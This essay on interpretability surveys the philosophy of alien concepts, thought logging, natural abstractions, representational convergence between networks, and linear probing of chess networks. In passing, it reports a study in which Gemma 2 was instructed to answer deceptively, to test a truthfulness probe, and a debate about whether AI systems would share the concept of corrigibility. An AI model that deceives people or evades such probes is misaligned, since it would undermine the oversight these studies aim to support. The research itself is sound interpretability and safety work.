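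Integration means learning to use the alien content itself. One seemingly easy way to do this is to introduce a new word. Suppose a red light on the system flashes whenever the system finds something in a category that people don't understand. People could define "gloobish" as "having the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes", and they would then have a word for something their language couldn't previously express.

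Cappelen and Dever accept that anyone can define a word, such as "gloobish", to mean whatever feature an AI system has found, but they call this "too cheap". Someone who knows no Greek could define "iliadic" as meaning whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean, and would still have no idea that the poem is about the anger of Achilles. People would need "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, not just "whatever the system has found". Speakers of human languages can sometimes achieve this by deferring to experts, but Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that this would work with an AI system, which may not know things in the way an expert does.

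Some philosophers go further and argue that human languages could represent anything that any language can. Even if they are right, humans might lack the mental abilities to understand some of what those languages could represent. A researcher could call an unfamiliar direction in a network "gloobish", record when it is active and test what it does. The word would make these findings easier to discuss, but the researcher would learn about the direction from the tests, not the word.

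### Eklund on what would count as alien

Cappelen and Dever suggest that when people don't recognise the facts that give a system's states their meaning, they should ask what makes those facts the relevant ones, and they are willing to repeat this question without end. In *AI and Alien Languages*, the philosopher Matti Eklund objects that meaning would then depend on an infinite series of further facts. He would prefer one general theory of meaning for all languages, with theories of particular languages as special cases.

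He adds that philosophers could already see, without AI, that their theories were too focused on humans by considering Swampman, an imaginary being that forms by chance as a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. Swampman seems to have thoughts but has no evolutionary history, so a theory that bases meaning on evolution can't be right for every possible thinker.

In *Three Kinds of Alienness*, Eklund (2024) sets a higher standard for alien content. He calls one language alien relative to another only if added elements give it a different structure. He compares the unknown cause of the shorter lifespans with "grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. The category is peculiar, but "grue" works like any other adjective. Even a language imagined by Jorge Luis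 Borges, which has no noun for the moon, doesn't meet Eklund's standard. As IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* explains, its speakers say "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned", which is odd but relies on ordinary verbs.

A language that met the standard might have sentences whose parts don't name or describe anything but work in some unfamiliar way. Or it might describe the world without sentences that are true or false. Milder cases also matter for interpretability. Eklund accepts that some categories like "grue" may be too strange for people to learn in practice, and a network that relied on one would be hard to understand even if its structure were familiar.

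The way a sentence looks can mislead people about its structure. "Mortal senile wise" doesn't look like a sentence, but some language could use it to mean that something is mortal, senile and wise. Conversely, an AI system's sentences could look like plain English but have a different underlying structure, because the system processes language so differently from the way people do. Eklund is unsure how plausible this is, since a general learning system could acquire English's actual structure. He sees less reason to expect human structure in a language that AI systems developed for themselves.

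A review of Eklund's *Alien Structure* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises his case for the possibility of alien languages as "Yes" followed by "Why not?" It would be remarkable if every possible language resembled the ones people happen to know. This is a good reason not to rule out alien languages, but it doesn't show that any existing AI system uses one.

### Recording a system's thoughts as sentences

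Researchers could still try to write down whatever human language can express. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that they should look for a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or intending that something be the case. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A system that believes a war has started is also very different from one whose goal is to start a war.

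Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which a second system would keep a running record of an AI system's most important attitudes. During a chess game, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move. An ideal log would also record the system's reasons and the mechanisms behind each entry.

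The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Davidson had limited the interpreter to behaviour, whereas Lewis allowed facts about the brain as well. Nobody has that much information about a person, but researchers can have nearly that much about an AI system.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, objects that several incompatible sets of attitudes may fit one system equally well. If so, a log would partly reflect its designers' choices. Suppose a system plans deliveries when a storm may be coming. On one reading, it thinks a storm has a 20% chance and counts the possible damage as 100. On another, it thinks the chance is 40% and counts the damage as 50. The expected loss is 20 either way. If the second reading halves the value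 of every outcome in a storm and multiplies the value of every outcome in good weather by 4/3, the two readings predict the same choice every time. But a log based on the first reading would describe a system that expects good weather more strongly and cares more about storms than a log based on the second would.

Propositions may also be the wrong unit. A system that believes it's Tuesday is also ready to accept endlessly many other statements, such as "it's Tuesday or raining." Chalmers would deal with this by logging only active or important attitudes. But suppose one network stores "it's Tuesday" and works out "it's Tuesday or raining" when asked, while another stores the longer statement directly. Both could get the same log entry, although changing what each has stored about Tuesday might have quite different effects. Maps and images don't divide neatly into sentences either, and Eklund's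 more extreme languages might have nothing that could be true or false.

Chalmers responds by broadening the idea to include generalised attitudes, among which he would count a mouse's map-like representation of places and perhaps even a thermostat's target temperature. He would invent new notation for contents that English can't express, while accepting that it might capture them imperfectly. He agrees that a description of the algorithm will often predict behaviour better than a log, but thinks a log would give people reasons they can understand. That makes a log a useful summary for some purposes, even if the system's own workings don't divide into beliefs and goals.

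### What looking inside adds

Quine's linguist could only watch and ask questions. AI researchers can also see the activations behind an answer, change them and run the same input again. They can therefore study what a state carries information about and what the system uses it for, two kinds of evidence that Chalmers finds in most theories of mental content.

In the storm example, researchers might find an internal value of 0.2 that rises when the forecast gets worse and matches how often storms arrive. That would be good evidence for the first reading, although the system's choices alone could never have shown which reading was right. Looking inside can also distinguish between explanations that have given the same predictions so far but would give different ones in a situation nobody has tried, which is more useful for safety.

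Seeing inside a network may not remove Quine's indeterminacy completely. *Soames on Quine and Davidson* (Byrne, 2023) discusses a version of Quine's thesis on which even all the truths of nature would not determine the correct translation. Finding the number 0.2 supports the first reading only if people accept that a number with those connections is a probability, and Quine could ask what justifies that step. Even seeing every activation wouldn't reveal whether a direction means "rabbit" or "attached rabbit part" if both would be present in all the same cases and have all the same effects.

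Some of the relevant facts may also lie outside the network. According to many philosophers, what "water" means depends partly on which substance is in the speaker's surroundings, so the word could have different meanings in two identical networks in different places. Chalmers suggests including facts about the surroundings when researchers know them, and otherwise using a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

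Quine thought that when the linguist settles on "rabbit", he assumes the speaker is enough like us to have a short word for whole rabbits and not for their parts or stages. This is a reasonable assumption about people, and researchers can test it for AI systems by checking whether networks with different designs and training data divide the world in the same way.

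## Whether different systems arrive at the same concepts

Someone studying an AI system has less reason than Quine's linguist to expect familiar concepts, but the person and the system may still have learned about the same world. A rabbit's parts move together, so any mind that has to predict what happens in a field may find a concept for whole rabbits useful. If the structure of the world makes some concepts widely useful, very different minds could arrive at them separately. Learning about the same world could then make up for some of the mental context that people and AI systems don't share.

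AI safety researchers call this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. John Wentworth, its best-known advocate, has worked with David Lorell on the mathematics of when two minds' concepts must match.

### Natural latents

A latent variable is something an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, such as a person and an AI system, that make the same predictions about some part of the world but may use different latent variables to do so.

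Suppose they both observe two things, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once an agent knows Λ, learning X₁ gives it no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂, so an agent could lose either one and still recover Λ.

Temperature is an example. In a sealed container of gas at equilibrium, measuring any sizeable region gives the temperature of the whole. Someone who already knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region from the exact motions of those in a distant one.

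The main theorem assumes that the person's latent and the system's latent both satisfy mediation. Under that assumption, every possible system latent contains enough information to work out the person's latent if and only if the person's latent is natural. Redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ each reveal the person's latent, so it is part of what they have in common, and the system's latent has to account for everything they have in common. Without redundancy this isn't guaranteed, because the system's latent could be a copy of X₁, which also satisfies mediation.

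Wentworth and Lorell consider a biased coin. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Before the flips, every bias from always tails to always heads is equally likely. Suppose the AI system's latent is the coin's exact bias, while the person has only the cruder idea that a batch is mostly heads or mostly tails.

The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches have nothing else in common. The person's idea nearly satisfies redundancy, since the batches have different majorities only about 2% of the time. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. As a rough check, 1,000 flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is seriously in doubt only if the bias is between 0.47 and 0.53. The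 chance of that is 6%, and the uncertainty is then about one bit, which gives an average of about 0.06 bits.

The theorem's margin of error is the error in mediation, which is zero here, plus twice the error in redundancy. Someone who knows the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, so the system's concept almost determines the person's. The reverse isn't true, because "mostly heads" could describe a bias of 0.6 or 0.9. The person's concept also fails mediation. If the first batch contains 900 heads, the second will probably contain about 900 too, and "mostly heads" doesn't explain why.

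If both agents use natural latents for the same observations, each can recover the other's. The bias is approximately a natural latent, since either batch gives a good estimate of it. But when the person's concept is cruder than the system's, as it is here, a researcher could find the person's concept in the system and still have no words for the system's finer one.

The theorem applies only where the two agents agree on predictions and on how to divide the world into parts. Natural latents also don't always exist. Even when one does, the calculation that recovers it from the system's latent could be very long, and it may not correspond to any single direction in the network. Wentworth and Lorell still expect many systems to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the parts are related, and a system with limited capacity benefits from small summaries.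 Their expectation is reasonable, but only experiments can show whether it holds for real networks.

### Comparing networks with each other

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they have different goals and learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are shadows of the same things, and a good enough learner might work out from either what those things are.

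The team tested this with 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. The individual numbers in the two models' activations don't correspond, so the researchers compared which items had similar activations within each model. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the most similar activations. They did the same for its caption, then counted how many of the ten pictures had their captions on the second list. If three of the ten matched, the score was 0.3. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average, and two that agreed completely would score 1.

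Language models that were better at predicting text tended to agree more with vision models. But the agreement scores reached only 0.16, meaning that the models shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining difference was noise or real disagreement.

A language model can learn which colour words tend to occur together in text, and researchers can calculate which colours tend to occur together in pictures. Both methods arrange the colours roughly as people perceive them, with similar colours close together.

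Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer workable solutions, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. The first reason doesn't apply to a system built for one narrow task, which might use shortcuts that other systems don't share. Systems may also receive different information. For example, it is hard to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a picture.

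Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a network's size can inflate its similarity scores. Some measures give positive scores even to unrelated random data when the activations have many dimensions and the samples are few. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match well by luck. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, and recalculated the best match each time. They then counted only the part of the real score above a level that shuffled pairs rarely reached.

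After this correction, measures of the overall arrangement correlated much less with language ability. For one common measure, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours match closely. When they looked for neighbours in much larger collections, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car. Pairs of vision models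 and pairs of language models still agreed fairly well in the large collections, with scores of 0.35 to 0.62.

Vision and language models still agreed when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood to 1% of the collection, so the models seem to share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100–250 words. Newer language models stopped following the upward trend when the researchers measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

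*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) argued that these studies disagree because their tests differ in strictness. Finding the same ten neighbours among 15 million items is much harder than among 1,024, so at least part of the drop in score is expected. Shi and colleagues also found that Gröger's correction can remove the trend in overall arrangement because it uses the best match over all layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, larger language models still tended to agree more with vision models. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangements are converging.

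Another 2026 paper, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separates agreement about relationships from agreement about distances. It reports that networks share relationships across the whole collection, as measured by the shortest set of links that joins every item. But Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this result adds little to the evidence from neighbours.

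Even coarse agreement would help someone trying to read a network, because they could expect to find something like "car" and would then need to check which finer distinctions the network makes. However, two networks could put the same pictures close together and still use them quite differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure doesn't by itself show that networks represent the same reality, and suggests studying how they use their representations in tasks.

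### Translating without a dictionary

If two networks arrange texts in similar enough ways, someone could learn to translate between them from the arrangements alone. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, vec2vec, that does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise whole texts. The program received embeddings of a million texts from one model and of a million different texts from another, so it never had the same text in both forms.

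Vec2vec converts embeddings from either model into a common format, and from there into the other model's format. It is trained to meet several requirements at once. Translated embeddings should be hard for a second network to distinguish from real ones. An embedding translated into the other format and back should end up where it started, and texts should keep the same similarities to each other after translation. When the researchers dropped individual requirements for one pair of models, the translations became about as bad as random guesses.

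Jha and colleagues tested each translation by finding the closest match among the second model's embeddings of 8,192 texts and checking whether it belonged to the right text. For text models built on different base networks, it did 82% to 100% of the time on material like the training texts, and 1% to 60% of the time on medical records. For translations to or from CLIP, a model that had also learned from pictures, the range was 0% to 72%. Even 1% is far better than chance, but the results depend heavily on the models and the subject. Training was also unstable, so the researchers made several attempts and kept the best.

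This is strong evidence that different text models share a lot of structure, at least when they have similar purposes. However, vec2vec translates into another model's embeddings, which people can use only because they can run that model on any text. Nobody can list the embeddings in a human mind, but people do have language, so a related possibility is to translate a system's internal language directly into English without any examples of correct translations.

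In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with sperm whales in mind and illustrated it with Welsh. Suppose someone knows that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, and herring eat mysidacea (small shrimp-like animals), and then comes across the Welsh sentences "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog".

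"Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and sharks are the only animals here that eat their own kind, so "siarc" probably means "shark". Sharks also eat salmon, so "eog" must mean "salmon". Salmon eat herring, which leaves "herring" as the meaning of "bennog". The reader can work this out without a dictionary because the two languages describe the same pattern of facts.

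For a simplified model of such languages, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the error rate of the best-fitting translation is very likely to be no more than a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

Here n is the number of things the known language describes, r is the number the unknown language describes, and d is the average number of facts about each thing. The number of available sentences is m, and α measures how far the two languages agree about the facts, from 0 for no connection to 1 for complete agreement. More sentences reduce the second term but not the first. If α halves, d must quadruple to keep the first term the same, so having more facts about each thing can make up for less agreement between the languages.

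This is encouraging for AI systems, which have very many connected elements. But the proof assumes that the correct translation is among the candidates, and the method picks the candidate whose sentences are most plausible overall. If a system had discovered something that people find implausible, the method might choose a more familiar but wrong translation. Davidson's principle of charity carries the same risk.

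The theory also doesn't guarantee that a correct translation would explain alien concepts. Goldwasser and colleagues define a correct translation as one that a mermaid fluent in both English and the whales' language would produce. If whales discussed their sonar in terms that English lacks, the mermaid might translate those terms only as "something about echolocation".

### A shared world or shared human data

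Most of the models in these studies learned from text that people wrote and pictures that people chose to take. They may agree because they all picked up human concepts, rather than because any system learning about the world would tend to arrive at those concepts. Koepke and colleagues point out that models trained on overlapping internet data should be expected to agree about broad categories. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to make systems resemble people, which could also make the systems resemble each other.

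The reason for the agreement may not matter to someone who only wants to interpret today's language models, but it would matter a great deal for a system that learned mainly from its own experience. If the world itself leads learners to human concepts, such a system should still have many of them, but there is much less reason to expect this if earlier systems merely copied people. Researchers found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which learned only by playing itself. This is some evidence for the first explanation, but chess is a small domain with rules that people invented.

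Similar designs can also make networks look alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. The untrained models had learned nothing, so their similarity must have come from their design or from the measure. Gröger and colleagues found this measure, among others, to be unreliable.

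Even systems trained on human data don't always learn human concepts. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied pictures with tiny alterations that make an image classifier give the wrong answer. A person might see an ordinary dog in such a picture while the classifier labels it "cat". Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the alterations added patterns that are typical of cat pictures but that people can't see, whereas some researchers had seen these mistakes as bugs in the classifier.

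Researchers altered many pictures to change how an image classifier would label them, then gave each picture the label the alteration was meant to produce. To a person, the collection would have looked mislabelled, with dogs called cats. The researchers then trained a new classifier on these pictures, and it worked on normal pictures. The patterns it had learned to associate with cats from the altered pictures of dogs must therefore also have been present in normal pictures of cats.

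Later work has disputed how general this explanation is. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the invisible patterns count as real, useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some alterations exploit a flaw in one network and don't involve such patterns. The original experiment still showed that a second classifier could learn patterns that the first had used and that people couldn't see. The fact that two machines use the same patterns is therefore weak evidence that people would recognise them. These classifiers had a narrow task, though, and more general systems may depend less on such patterns.

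Differences can also exist within familiar categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how well items fitted categories such as birds and furniture. The data covered 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers grouped the items by their activations in more than 40 language models and compared these groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the models scored about 0.55 at their best layers.

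The models matched human judgments much less closely on which items were typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so in a model that matched them, one might expect the activation for "bird" to be closer to the one for "robin" than to the one for "penguin". For most models, the correlation between an item's closeness to its category and its human typicality rating was below 0.2. Size didn't help much. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, matched the human categories at least as well as some models 100 times larger, so this test doesn't show that larger models are converging on human concepts.

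Shani and colleagues think the difference arises because language models compress information more than people do. They scored each way of grouping the items, penalising groups for preserving more information about individual items and for being more spread out. By this standard, the models' groups were more efficient than human categories. The researchers suggest that human categories keep extra detail because it helps with flexible reasoning. However, they formed the models' groups with a method that minimises the spread within each group, which biased the comparison in the models' favour. The result for typicality is better evidence of a difference, although a model might represent typicality in some way other than the distance between two words.

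### What Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth suggests that most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI comes down to whether this is true.

Wentworth thinks that if natural abstraction fails, human concepts may have no short and reliable translation into an AI system's concepts. People would then be unable to give the system goals or instructions that it represented correctly, and interpretability researchers would at best find rough correlations that break down in new situations. Wentworth says he would then be as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, but he gives this scenario only about a 10–20% chance. He thinks it more likely that most human concepts would translate well even into a very powerful system's concepts.

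Yudkowsky's position in a reply is more qualified than the phrase "utterly alien" suggests. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and least in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, a system that has no such thing as effort might lack the concept "easy to understand" and instead classify problems by which of several kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, which is roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it. Both are among the concepts that safety researchers would most like to find.

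Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives some reason to take this distinction seriously, because it applies only when two agents make the same predictions about the same things. Electrons behave the same way whoever is studying them, but a staircase offers different possibilities to a person and to a robot on wheels, so the two may have little reason to share a concept of "climbable". Koepke and colleagues make a similar comparison with animals, citing the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species has its own perceptual world, made up of differences in heat for a tick and echoes for a bat.

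One commenter objected that a system that predicts people well would probably need a concept of human values, because people's values affect what they do. This seems right, but the same commenter saw little reason to expect the system's own values to resemble human ones. Researchers could find that a system has an accurate concept of what humans want and still not know what the system is trying to achieve. Similarly, a system could use the concept "easy for humans to understand" when writing an explanation and a completely different concept when planning its own work.

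Yudkowsky guesses that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about whether developers can reliably train a system to pursue a particular goal, even if one of its concepts matches that goal well. Better interpretability wouldn't settle that question. Wentworth doubts that they disagree about it, because he also doesn't expect current training methods to do this reliably.

Finding that networks have similar concepts of cars and dogs can't settle whether Wentworth or Yudkowsky is right, because Yudkowsky also expects some overlap there. Concepts about actions would be a better test, especially in systems that learned by acting and had little human data. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) observes that researchers have studied convergence in vision and language but have hardly explored it in systems that predict the results of actions. Wentworth's view would gain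 support if such systems developed similar concepts of tools and obstacles despite having different bodies and training. Yudkowsky's would gain support if concepts of objects matched best, concepts of actions less well, and concepts about the system itself least.

Language models already show a hint of this pattern. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that the models resembled each other mainly in the stages that process the input, not in the calculations that turn it into a decision. But the study covered only language models of similar design and didn't compare them with people.

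Researchers could also repeat the same tests on each new generation of models. Huh and colleagues predict that agreement will rise as models improve, while Yudkowsky's view suggests that it will eventually fall for the concepts that matter most. Failing to find a matching feature wouldn't prove that the concept is missing, since a sparse autoencoder trained twice on the same network can produce different features.

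Similar arrangements of activations wouldn't be enough either, because the same concept can have different effects in different contexts. Suppose researchers found what may be a system's representation of "easy to understand" and strengthened it. If the system then chose simpler examples and explained more of its steps, including on subjects the researchers hadn't used to find it, that would be better evidence for Wentworth's view than any similarity score.

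## Using probes to look for concepts people already have

Researchers often use probes to check whether a network represents a particular concept, such as "easy to understand" or "the king is in danger", which comparisons between whole networks don't reveal. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. Most probes are linear, so they only multiply and add. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) calls linear probing one of the simplest and most widely used ways to look for a concept inside a language model.

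### How a linear probe works

Chess players value having both of their bishops, which they call the bishop pair. To find out whether a layer of a chess network represents the bishop pair, researchers would take these steps:

1. Collect thousands of positions and label each one 1 if the player to move has both bishops, or 0 if not.
2. Run the network on every position and save the layer's activation, x.
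3. Find a weight for each neuron, which together make up a list w, and one extra number b. The aim is for w·x + b to be positive for positions with the label 1 and negative for the rest. (The dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up.)
4. Predict "bishop pair" for a new position if w·x + b is positive.
5. Count how often this is right on positions that played no part in step 3.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, w is (1.5, −1, −0.5) and b is −1. For the activation (2, 0, 1), the total is 3 − 0 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe predicts a bishop pair. For (0, 1, 2), the total is 0 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −3, so the probe predicts no bishop pair. If the property is a quantity, such as how many pawns ahead a player is, the total itself is the prediction.

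Fitting the probe doesn't change the network. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, which researchers can later try to strengthen or remove.

### Whether the probe has learned the property itself

A probe can score highly even if the network hadn't worked out the property. An activation often contains enough information to identify the input, so a powerful probe could learn the property from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeping it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo couldn't have learned these labels, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

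| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on real labels and its accuracy on random ones selectivity. The neural network probe was very slightly more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels, but it could memorise almost any labels, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was a little more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

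The choice of control matters too. Hewitt and Liang's control gives each word the same label everywhere. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this may make the control too easy, because a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Researchers can instead design a control to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed activations from successive points in a language model's written reasoning. A probe might have scored well just by recognising each activation's position in the sequence, so one of the study's controls gave every position its own random label.

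### Properties a network may not use

Even a selective probe shows only that a network contains the information, not that the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained networks on language tasks, only some of which required a property such as tense. Probes could read the property about equally well whether or not the task required it.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studied small transformers that complete sequences of nested brackets. After "([{", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "}". A probe could partly read how many brackets were open, with a correlation of 0.67 between its predictions and the true number, but removing the directions it used didn't make the network less accurate. Blocking the flow of information from an opening bracket to its matching closing bracket lowered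 accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one point.

In further experiments, researchers changed the same information, the number of open brackets, at the point where the network selects which earlier token to use, and this did have an effect. A property can therefore look unused because researchers removed it in the wrong place.

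A probe and a network can also use different parts of the same activation. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2, a Google language model, to answer deceptively and examined a probe that reads from its activations whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. Of the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 2 were among the 16 that most affected the model's answer. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap was smaller (12% against 8.5%) when they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half.

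### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used probes to find human chess concepts in AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. They left out AlphaZero's search program and studied only its neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win.

The researchers wrote 116 of the concepts themselves, such as whether a player has the bishop pair or a pawn that can't move without exposing the king. The rest came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose formulas for judging a position include human ideas such as king safety, mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and material (what the pieces are worth). They trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points in its training, using up to 100,000 positions to fit each probe and about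 30,000 others to test it. Each activation contained 16,384 numbers, so they penalised probes for using many of them.

Many concepts were barely readable until about 32,000 steps into a million-step training run, then quickly became much easier to read. In the trained network, probe accuracy typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. From 64,000 steps onwards, probes at the tenth layer predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position, one of the most complex concepts, with an r² above 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Accuracy for whether the opponent was threatening immediate checkmate kept rising all the way through the network, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead.

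For comparison, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board, on an untrained network and on random labels. These probes generally did poorly on the concepts that became readable later, so the network must have made the information easier to read. A second training run gave similar results.

The network's play changed at about the same time. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games by different versions before seeing the probe results. He thought the version from 16,000 steps understood material crudely and the version from 32,000 steps understood it solidly. The later version won all 100 games between the two. The researchers also tried to use only the difference in pieces to predict the network's estimate of who would win. The values this implied for each piece approached the conventional ones. But the researchers didn't change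 any activations, so the evidence that the network uses these concepts is indirect.

The result matters because copying people can't explain it. Material and king safety help any player win. However, the test positions came from human games, the kind in which people developed these concepts. The probes might have done worse on positions from AlphaZero's games against itself.

A probe's mistakes can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the prediction favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen, usually partway through an exchange. They suggest that AlphaZero's network has to predict such captures, whereas Stockfish's formula doesn't have to because its search program can handle them.

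The later layers were harder to understand. Most of the human concepts had stopped getting easier to read by then, and a few had become harder to read. The researchers also split the activations into recurring patterns without labels, but they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

### A chess network whose later layers look less human

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a sharper decline in another network, a transformer with 270 million parameters from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). This network was trained on positions from 10 million human games to predict the chance of winning that Stockfish would assign to each possible move. It plays at grandmaster level by picking the move with the highest prediction, without searching ahead.

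Lomasov and colleagues used a collection of positions that experts had labelled with strategic ideas. They chose six ideas, including control of the centre, knight outposts (secure squares for a knight in enemy territory) and advancing the pawns on the king's side. They trained three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. Two were linear and used only the activation of the last token, which represents the move. The third was a small neural network that used the activations of every token.

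At layers 2 and 5, the linear probes were mostly 70–85% accurate. By layer 15, their accuracy had fallen to 50–65%, where guessing would get roughly 50%. The paper sums this up as "early layers think like humans, late layers think like aliens", and concludes that the representations that win games diverge from human ones.

A less dramatic explanation for the decline is that the network no longer needs knight outposts by the last layers, where the activation of the move token has to produce a prediction about winning. The network may already have used outposts to reach that prediction, and a chance of winning is itself a familiar concept. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports understandable features in the late layers of Leela Chess Zero, another strong network. One was active almost exclusively on the square where the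 network's preferred move would end. Another usually indicated that the network rated the position very highly. These were selected examples from a different network, but they show that a late layer can lose some human concepts and still contain others.

The high scores in the early layers are also open to question. If a position illustrates advancing the king's-side pawns, the network probably chooses one of those advances. A probe that reads the move token could recognise the move and learn which label usually goes with it, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes could recognise words. Giving each move a random label would have tested for this, but Lomasov and colleagues report no control task and no scores for the raw input or an untrained network.

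The third probe shows how much a score can depend on the probe. It could have matched one of the linear probes by ignoring every token except the last, but it did considerably worse. For pawn play in the centre, it scored 67% and the linear probe scored 82%, so the third probe, as trained, did not recover information that was available.

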